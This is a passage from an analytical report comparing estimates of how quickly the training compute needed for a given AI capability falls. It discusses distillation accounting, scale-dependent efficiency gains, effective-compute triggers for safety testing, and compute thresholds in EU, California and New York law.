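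Each family on its own gives a different answer. With k from the Llama 2 models the rate is 4-fold, and with k from Llama 3.1 it is 20-fold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to discard it. They also tried other methods on the same collection of models:

| Method | Yearly fall (factor) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, record-setting models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
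| k from Llama families, models with the highest b so far | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models, record-setting models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| k from all models, models with the highest b so far | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Single regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Lines at fixed capability levels | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 |

The rates that use all models to estimate k are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through all of them attributes some of the gain from better methods to compute. This also makes it hard to separate the two effects in the single regression.

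The last row uses almost the same method as Scher, and its median of 10-fold is not far from his 16-fold. Ho and colleagues put these lines in an appendix because they considered them unreliable. Scher objects that the lines use more models than the main method, which does depend on just 12 Llamas for k. But more models do not help much when each line has only a few points. As an example of what can go wrong, Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, this would be a 5^12-fold reduction in compute, or about 244 million-fold.

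The 6-fold figure and Scher's 16-fold or 60-fold figures also apply to different frontiers. Ho and colleagues measured how much methods had improved in the models with the best scores, and converted that improvement into compute savings. Scher tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach a score earlier models had already achieved. The two sets of estimates would agree only if better methods saved the same proportion of compute at every scale.

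### Whether to count distilled models

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because the compute used to train the teacher model would go uncounted. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, and took only 3% of the compute. Counting DistilBERT as an ordinary model would make training look more than thirty times as efficient, although nobody could have trained it without first training BERT.

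Scher considers the exclusion unprincipled because existing models will by default help to train new ones, by writing training data, acting as teachers or helping with the research. A forecast of how little compute someone needs to catch up should therefore include that help. He allows for cases where a company blocks access to its models, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut OpenAI's employees off from Claude.

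Scher has the better argument for catch-up progress, because a developer who wants to match an old score does not have to train the teacher model again. The case for excluding distillation is strong when estimating how far better methods will raise the best score. Anson Ho notes in the same review that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce existing capabilities with less compute but does not make higher capabilities possible at 10^25 FLOP.

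Adding the distilled models back lowered Ho and colleagues' estimate only from about 6-fold to about 5-fold. This is a weak test of the dispute because the estimate tracks record-setting models, and most distilled models are smaller and less capable than those. But even among the models with the highest b, the rates for each Llama family barely changed.

Every estimate probably still includes some help from other models. If training had become ten times as efficient every year, it would have improved a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain this, given how similar the two designs are, and thinks better training data explains a large part of the gain. Much of the newer data is text that other models wrote, and developers rarely say how much of it they used.

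### Reasoning and familiar benchmarks

Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort but counted only training compute, so a developer can appear to save training compute by letting the model write more tokens for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.9 on the index with reasoning and 41 without it, a gap of nearly two of Scher's levels. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models reached the same scores on science and mathematics benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

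Scher thinks this matters little for dangerous capabilities, because running a model costs little in absolute terms. He cites a paper in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 per exploit. At that price, the important question is whether a model can do the task at all. The commenter replied that inference cost matters for tasks people currently pay for, and that training compute used to be a good measure of cost only because inference cost rose with it. Scher's defence is therefore reasonable for an attacker who needs one exploit, but his rate overstates how much cheaper a capability has become for an ordinary business.

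The commenter also worried that later models are more heavily tuned to well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported with ones they had not. Models did better on the reported ones by 0.12 capability units, or two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. With k at 0.168, 0.12 units correspond to a factor of two in training compute, which could explain part of a 16-fold rate but not most of it. However, the test averages over all models, and the bias in catch-up rates depends on whether later models trained with less compute are more heavily tuned than the higher-compute models they match.

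Given all this, Ho guesses that the training compute for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He is unsure partly because a direct comparison of two models gives a fall of only 2-fold to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b took as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark. Ho's guess and Scher's 20-fold are much closer to each other than the headline figures of 3 and 60, and the data don't rule out either.

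### What separates the record holders from cheap models

Mertens and colleagues measured the differences between developers that Whitfill had warned about. Their regression explains a model's MMLU-Pro score, on a logit scale, by its training compute, its release period and its developer. Whatever remains they attribute to the individual model. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the logit of the score, so they can convert every other effect into compute:

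compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.79)

Microsoft's effect of 1.41 means that a small developer would have needed about 60 times as much compute for the same score. For DeepSeek the factor is 2.3. Models from the same company differ almost as much. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th percentile. On a mathematics benchmark this ratio was 186, possibly because some developers had aimed for high scores in mathematics.

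These differences are as large as a year of progress at Scher's highest rate. A line through five or six models can therefore fall steeply just because the first model came from a wasteful developer and the last from an efficient one.

Progress shared by all developers was slower. Between the year to September 2023 and the period from July 2024 to March 2025, it cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, this is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training. The regression shows the full gain by the middle period, which ended in June 2024, and no further gain after that. Among the ten major developers alone, the coefficients imply a factor of only 2.2 over the whole time, which is not statistically distinguishable from no progress.

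Compute matters most for the top scores. The logit of the score rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The regression attributes 2.9 to additional compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the difference between the two companies. It subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less compute-efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

Methods matter much more for reaching a low score than for setting the record. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and shared progress and company-specific techniques contributed about equally to that fall. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company's private methods do little to raise the record but help a lot in making small, efficient models.

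The paper counts teacher models, from which smaller models are distilled, among a company's private methods. The compute it lists for Minitron 4B is enough for only about 100 billion training tokens, at six operations per parameter per token. Nvidia needed so little because it made the model by cutting down a larger one and then distilling from it. Some of the 50-fold saving therefore comes from leaving out the compute used to train the larger model.

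When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the training compute needed fell close to 8,000-fold instead of 50-fold. If both falls happened between January 2023, when a model first passed 15%, and March 2025, when the data end, the yearly rates are about 60-fold and 6-fold. The choice of developers alone can move a catch-up estimate across most of the published range. The higher rate is less certain, because Mertens and colleagues mention the larger fall only in passing, and the most extreme models are the most likely to stand out because of benchmark tuning or a faulty estimate.

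The finding about the record has two limits. The compute figures for most large closed models are outsiders' estimates, though compute remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues dropped those models. The finding also leaves out ten reasoning models. With them included, progress at the top depended less on training compute, and most records since then have come from reasoning models.

### Scher's forecast for September 2026

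DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index and took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than any earlier model at that level. Scher expected a 20-fold fall within a year, so he predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and gave an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. The commenter who had criticised the method made a similar prediction of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall.

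The date has passed, but the forecast cannot be resolved as written because a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 4.0 of the index. The best models scored 50 on it, compared with 73 on the previous version, The Decoder reported. The new version dropped three benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, according to VentureBeat. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several more tests with harder ones and changed the weights. When it announced another update on 6 August, the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 63, so no model had reached 65 on the new scale with any amount of compute. The methodology page now covers version 5.0.1, which has nine evaluations.

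A score of 65 on the new index would require a much better model than Scher had in mind. A fairer test would be to find the least training compute used by any model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same set of benchmarks.

In August 2026, Alibaba's small model Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion (Willison, 2026). The best models of January had scored 50 on an easier version of the index and up to 73 on the old index, so Qwen 3.8 27B would probably have scored above 65 on the old one.

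Qwen 3.8 27B may have taken a lot of compute to train despite its small size. If it uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, Scher's central figure of 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough for only 1.2 trillion training tokens. Alibaba trained the older Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion. Training Qwen 3.8 27B on that many would have taken 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above Scher's interval and only slightly below what DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion parameters per token could train on more than 10 trillion tokens and still meet the central forecast. Checking whether any such model matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by the deadline requires scores from a common set of tests and training figures that developers often do not publish.

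## Effective compute: when an efficiency gain carries over to the largest models

Researchers mostly measure training efficiency on scores that some model has already reached. To predict the next record, they have to extrapolate the gain to larger training runs. They do this by calculating effective compute, which is the training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and its methods are ten times as efficient as an older reference method, the model's effective compute is 10^26 FLOP, the amount the reference method would have needed for the same score. This is only correct if the factor of ten, which is usually measured on smaller models, still holds at 10^25 FLOP.

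### From AlexNet to a 7.5-million-fold increase

Hernandez and Brown (2020), then at OpenAI, made an early estimate of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained a series of image classifiers and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. The most efficient design needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet by 2018, and 44 times less by 2019. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain and concluded that the effective compute of the largest experiments had grown 7.5-million-fold. They called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

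To interpret the number, they imagined scaling up 2012 models with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that", until they matched what 2018 models could do. The factor of 25 comes from image classifiers at a 2012 level of accuracy, while the 300,000 comes from much larger systems, many of which were built for other tasks. Multiplying the two assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale and on every task.

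Some of their own data support the assumption. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months, and the compute needed to match the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later network, halved every 17 months. But in machine translation, the compute needed fell 61-fold in only three years. Another network, VGG-11, was a step backwards when judged by AlexNet's accuracy, because it needed more compute than AlexNet to reach every accuracy that AlexNet could reach, yet it achieved a higher accuracy in the end.

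Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low because it leaves out the gains that made new abilities possible. They guessed that scaling DQN, an early game-playing program, up to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did. Some such comparisons give astronomical factors that mean little, so Hernandez and Brown recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

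Later work often expresses effective compute as a growth rate. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) restates the nine-month halving time for image recognition as a nine-month doubling time of effective compute, comparing how much a year of progress and extra compute each add to performance. A single doubling time again treats small and large models alike.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* replaces the single factor with a function of compute. If the old method needs compute C to reach some performance and the new method needs C / f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. Effective compute can use one multiplier for all models only if f is constant. If the old method levels off below that performance, no amount of compute would be enough, so the gain is undefined.

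### Small gains from most changes

A team led by Hans Gundlach, who also led *The Price of Progress*, tested whether f is constant for language models. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one component of a modern model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Their test model was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

Most of the tested changes saved little compute. A newer activation function, the formula that determines how strongly each artificial neuron responds, gave a 1.17-fold gain. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate gave less than 1.05-fold. The largest gains were just under twofold.

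Separate gains also seem to overlap. If the gains from four of the changes multiplied, reverting all four at once should have reduced compute efficiency by a factor of 3.4, but the reduction was only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach's team suggests that components from the same period work well together, so replacing just one reduces efficiency disproportionately. The overlap may be smaller, since the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7. Either way, multiplying a list of published gains will probably overstate effective compute.

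The team added estimates from other papers for changes they could not test, and explained a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a halving time of eight months, which implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

### Transformers gain more at larger scale

To look for the missing gain, the team trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network, at a range of sizes. For each type, they fitted

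loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the prediction error that would remain with unlimited compute. The exponent α, which determines how fast extra compute reduces the rest of the error, was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal gives

LSTM compute ∝ (transformer compute)^(0.093 / 0.067)

The exponent is about 1.39, so the transformer's advantage grows as its compute to the power 0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. With equal exponents, the advantage would be the same at every scale.

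A transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP (7.9 times in a later revision) and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The method was the same at both points, but while its training compute grew 30-fold between them, its effective compute, with the LSTM as the reference, grew 124-fold.

The second large change was in how developers divided compute between parameters and data. Under the older Kaplan rule, they put most additional compute into more parameters. The later Chinchilla rule increases parameters and training data at about the same rate. The team calculated the effect from published scaling laws instead of training new models. By their formula, the new rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, 1.2 at 10^20 and 9.4 at 2 × 10^23, so a test at 10^20 would have given developers little reason to adopt it.

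Extended to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the results imply a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold over LSTMs. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 846 and Chinchilla scaling a factor of almost 10, which together make up about 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach's team calls 2 × 10^23 FLOP the compute frontier of 2025, but that figure comes from a trend line through notable models. Some training runs used much more compute, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which used about 16 times as much.

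If gains depend on scale, the growth of effective compute also depends on the reference method. The team considered a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

### Extrapolating from 10^17 to 10^23 FLOP

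Even the 26-fold figure is an extrapolation, because it implies an LSTM trained with about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, and according to Epoch AI all the LSTM runs used less than 10^17. Reaching 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating by at least another five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho points out in the same review that scale-dependence might change with scale, so the two lines may not stay straight.

Small errors in the slopes also have large effects on the estimate. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a 3,360-fold total gain by 2023. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives estimates from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still gives 6,930-fold, about twice the revised estimate. The two scale-dependent changes account for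 most of the gain in all these variants.

A poorly tuned LSTM would also exaggerate the transformer's advantage. The team lowered its LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 by switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. On the fitted LSTM curve, achieving the same improvement by adding compute would take about eight times as much, more than the gap between the two designs at 10^15 FLOP. The team found little earlier research on scaling LSTMs and accepts that better settings might exist.

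The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale in small models. The size of that advantage at 10^23 FLOP is still a guess, and probably nobody will train an LSTM with that much compute to measure it.

### Gains that shrink or appear only in large models

Better training data may save less compute in larger models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and newer designs and training recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

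A small model can learn from only a limited amount of text, so it benefits when developers remove the worst of it. A large model can learn from more, and heavy filtering can leave so little text that developers have to repeat it many times, which makes the model worse. If this is right, multiplying the compute of a large run by 12 would overstate its effective compute. On the invented score curve, this is the case where only small models gain and the record stays the same.

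Other methods bring little or nothing until models are large. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mostly on small models that already had enough memory, so its benefit was easy to miss. The paper sorts methods into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Its experiments used a single model size, so the sorting depends mainly on earlier papers.

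Mixture-of-experts designs may also belong to the second group. Gundlach's team counted them as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, one of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and one of 20-fold at 10^20. Their estimates conflict, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

Promising results from small experiments don't always carry over to larger models. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". DeepSeek had the opposite experience with reinforcement learning.

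### Does effective compute really grow exponentially?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses the transformer results to argue against claims that training efficiency grows exponentially. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and never improved their methods again. If the transformer's advantage then grew tenfold because they trained larger models, an analyst who took LSTMs as the reference would report seven years of algorithmic progress at 39% a year. Byrnes suspects that much of the progress implied by the eight-month halving time comes from this effect. He guesses that better learning algorithms, apart from transformers and Chinchilla scaling, have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year.

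One commenter replied that the data behind the halving time include models from many dates and sizes, so the regression should show no progress if later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute. That would work if date and compute varied independently, but they are strongly correlated, as the commenter acknowledged. The regression also uses the same scaling exponents for all models, so it cannot represent a gain that grows with scale, and the gain may appear as an effect of release date instead. Byrnes is probably right that this inflated the estimate, though nobody knows by how much.

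Another commenter objected that Gundlach's team had tested only about six of more than forty innovations, and that Muon, a newer training algorithm, roughly halves the compute needed by itself. A member of the team answered that Muon and most of the others came after 2023, the last year their study covers. This is a fair defence, but it means the study cannot show how fast methods have improved since then.

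Byrnes also criticises an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put algorithmic progress at about fourfold a year in 2025. Over seven years, that rate would produce a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds implausible. Commenters pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate and may believe that progress used to be slower.

Byrnes suspects that some of the fourfold gain counts the same improvement twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, and the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. Its engineers then get the share back to 60%, so the company can do twice as many operations as before. If it counts a factor of 2 for the chips and another 1.5 for the engineering, it will report three times the effective compute. According to a commenter, large training runs used between 38% and 55% of their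 chips' capacity from 2022 to 2025. Much of the engineering may therefore have gone into preventing a decline.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that trains a model matching GPT-2 for $73. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5 and more efficient use of the chips 2.5. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or a little less than twofold a year, at a scale far below that of today's largest models.

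Forethought, a research organisation, calculates how much slower progress would have been without larger training runs. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 shrinks to 155-fold, and efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Most of the remaining gain still comes from the switch to transformers.

This matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap them at 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a run at the cap could do what used to take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the proposal would also restrict research on algorithms. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on larger runs, the cap would limit capabilities for longer and the case for restricting research would be weaker. The argument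 mainly concerns pre-training methods, and a developer under the cap could still distil from existing larger models.

### Distillation on the invented curve

As Ho observed in his review, distillation lowers the compute needed for known capabilities without giving the largest run higher ones. On the invented curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, and the largest run, at 10^26 FLOP, scores 50. Suppose a developer uses that model as a teacher to train a student with 10^24 FLOP, and the student scores 48. An ordinary model would need 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP for that score, so the student looks 63 times as efficient. If an analyst applies that factor to the largest run, its effective compute becomes 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP and its predicted score 68. But the largest run has no better teacher to learn from, so if nothing else has changed, it still scores 50, 18 points below the prediction.

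The student's gain also depends on how much of the teacher's compute one includes. If the student bears all of it, the total is 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. An ordinary model could have reached 48 with less, so the gain of 63 turns into a loss, a factor of 0.62. A third option is to divide the teacher's compute equally among all its students:

| Teacher's compute | FLOP counted for one student | Apparent gain | Predicted score for a 10^26 run |
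|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 10^24 | 63 | 68 |
| Shared among 100 students | 2 × 10^24 | 32 | 65 |
| Shared among 10 students | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.7 | 58 |
| Charged in full | 1.01 × 10^26 | 0.62 | 48 |

None of these rules predicts the correct score of 50. Changing how one counts the teacher's compute cannot make a gain for student models carry over to the largest run.

Leaving out the teacher's training compute gives the extra compute needed by someone who already has access to the teacher, the relevant figure for predicting how soon others can match an old score. Counting it in full gives the compute needed by someone who has no access to a suitable teacher and must train one first. But doing this for every student counts the same training run repeatedly. Ten students would appear to have taken 1.01 × 10^27 FLOP, when the teacher and all ten together took 1.1 × 10^26.

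Dividing the teacher's compute among the students gives the correct total and suits a developer planning a family of models. However, each student then seems to become more efficient whenever the developer trains another one. The gain is only 1.2 with two students but 5.7 with ten, although the first two models have not changed. If the developer also sells access to the teacher, it is unclear why all of the teacher's compute should be assigned to the students. Lawmakers face the same choice when they set compute thresholds.

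An analyst estimating the training compute of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student can overlook the student's own base model as well as its teacher. Fine-tuning the student took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. But it started from a Qwen2.5 model, and training a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher's base model took another 3.3 × 10^24. Adding all of that to the student's total brings it to 6.8 × 10^24, while dividing it equally among the teacher's six students brings the total to 4.0 × 10^24. These totals leave out reinforcement learning and the compute used to generate the samples. Counting the teacher in full gives about twice the total that ignoring it does, whereas counting only the fine-tuning makes the total more than a thousand times too small.

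Distillation can still help raise the best score indirectly, because a student model can outperform its teacher if the developer filters out the teacher's mistakes, as DeepSeek did. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. In such cases, the gain in the best score has to come from filtering or further training, and we can't infer its size from the compute saved in reaching an older score.

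### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

A developer can also use effective compute to decide when to test its models for dangerous abilities. For example, a company might promise to repeat its tests whenever a new model has four times the effective compute of the last one it tested. This is sensible because a rule based on training compute alone would not account for better methods, but the company then has to estimate how much its methods have improved.

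If the company's training compute stays constant, the timing of its tests depends entirely on that estimate. At the tenfold yearly gain that Ho considers most likely, the company has to test again after seven months. His 80% interval runs from twofold a year, which would require a test after two years, to 50-fold, which would require one after four months. Estimates for post-training, the stages after pre-training, are even weaker. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic put the yearly gain from post-training at threefold, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning.

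The company must also choose a reference method and keep using it. On the curves fitted by Gundlach's team, quadrupling a transformer's effective compute takes 2.7 times the training compute if the reference is an LSTM, but four times if the reference is the same transformer design.

A company that measures efficiency gains on small models can miss a test it should have run. Suppose a new method makes training 1.5 times as efficient in small experiments but 3 times as efficient at full scale, and the company also doubles its training compute. It will calculate a threefold increase in effective compute when the true increase is sixfold, and if threefold is below its trigger for testing, it will skip the tests. If the gain instead shrinks with scale, or came from distillation, the company may test a model that is hardly better than the last. That takes time and money, but a skipped test could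 leave a dangerous ability undiscovered. A company that relies on small experiments would therefore be safer if it lowered its trigger or also tested at fixed intervals.

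## Compute thresholds in EU, California and New York law

Lawmakers have so far used raw training compute, without correcting for better methods, to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 FLOP in the California and New York laws. All three laws are meant to cover models at the absolute capability frontier. New York's law, as first signed, also covered some cheaper models distilled from the best ones, but the legislature removed that clause before the law took effect.

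### The EU's moving standard and fixed number

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A model is classified as posing a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

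According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the level that counts as "high-impact" will change as capabilities increase. The legal standard therefore follows the absolute capability frontier, while the training-compute threshold meant to represent it stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. It can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof and must comply in the meantime. Promising good safeguards is not enough to avoid the classification.

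The European Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that such models may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software built around a model. But until the Commission adopts benchmarks or other indicators, providers only have to notify it of models that meet the compute threshold, so it would have to find the others itself.

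The duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to investigate and fine companies since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What counts towards 10^25 FLOP

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it allows several exceptions:

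| Compute used to | Counts |
|---|---|
| Pre-train and fine-tune the model | Yes |
| Train existing weights that the developer starts from or merges in | Yes |
| Generate synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generate synthetic data that is public | No |
| Train the teacher from which the model is distilled | No |
| Train auxiliary models, such as the reward models used in reinforcement learning | No |
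| Evaluate the model, or run experiments from which only the researchers learn | No |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The developer's compute estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the exception for teachers leaves out the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that went into the teacher's base model. The student's own base model and fine-tuning count, and together they took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the training samples also counts, unless they are public. At two operations per active parameter per token, the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek kept took roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOP to generate. Even if DeepSeek had thrown away nine samples out of ten, generating them all would have taken about a thousandth of the compute used for the teacher's base model, and the student's total would still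 be about a third of the threshold.

Its teacher, R1, was also below the threshold. R1's later training added little to the compute of its base model, so R1 tied with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics using only about a third of the compute at which EU law presumes high-impact capabilities.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that a distilled model's compute includes the compute of the larger model it came from. The Commission's list of exceptions contradicts this, at least for the compute used to train the larger model. A company's own distilled models may still be covered in another way, because the Commission treats anything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as an example. This would not apply to someone who distils another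 provider's model into a student model with a separate base.

A company that modifies a model it did not build takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

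DeepSeek's fine-tuning used about 0.06% of the compute used to train the Qwen base model, far below the guidelines' one-third threshold. Yet it produced a model that beat o1-mini on both competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond. Under the guidelines, a modification should matter if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third rule is only an indication of such a change, and a poor one for distillation.

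### California and New York start at 10^26

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defines this as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Operations used in later fine-tuning and other modifications also count toward the threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

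Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, while developers that meet only the compute test must publish a shorter transparency report for each model. A California State Assembly committee said the bill targets developers of "the most powerful and expensive models".

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. The amendments bring the law close to California's. She signed them on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

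The new wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier model as "a foundation model that was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, this much compute, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model is not covered.

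| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | Presumption that the company can contest | The model is a frontier model | The model is a frontier model |
| Developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training of the teacher | Does not count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
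| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Models below the threshold | Commission can designate them | Not covered | Not covered |

### The distillation clause did not survive

New York's original definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by applying knowledge distillation to such a model, if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*.

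The amending act repealed and replaced the whole article. The new definition of a frontier model consists of the compute threshold and the counting rule quoted above, neither of which mentions distillation. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* also reports that the final law leaves out distilled models. A distilled model could still qualify if its own training passed 10^26 operations. On the plain wording, its teacher's training would not count toward that total, because the student has its own original training run.

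The deleted clause was the only part of the three laws written for capabilities that get cheaper through copying, but it would have covered few copies. DeepSeek's samples cost about $10,000. If the $5 million threshold referred to the cost of making the distilled model, as seems likely, an outsider could have distilled a frontier model at DeepSeek's prices and stayed far below it. The clause would mainly have applied to large companies that spend millions on small versions of their own best models, and New York law already covers most of those companies because of their larger models. Removing it therefore had a limited effect on the spread of capabilities, although it did free those companies from publishing reports on their small models.

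### What happens to a fixed threshold as training gets cheaper

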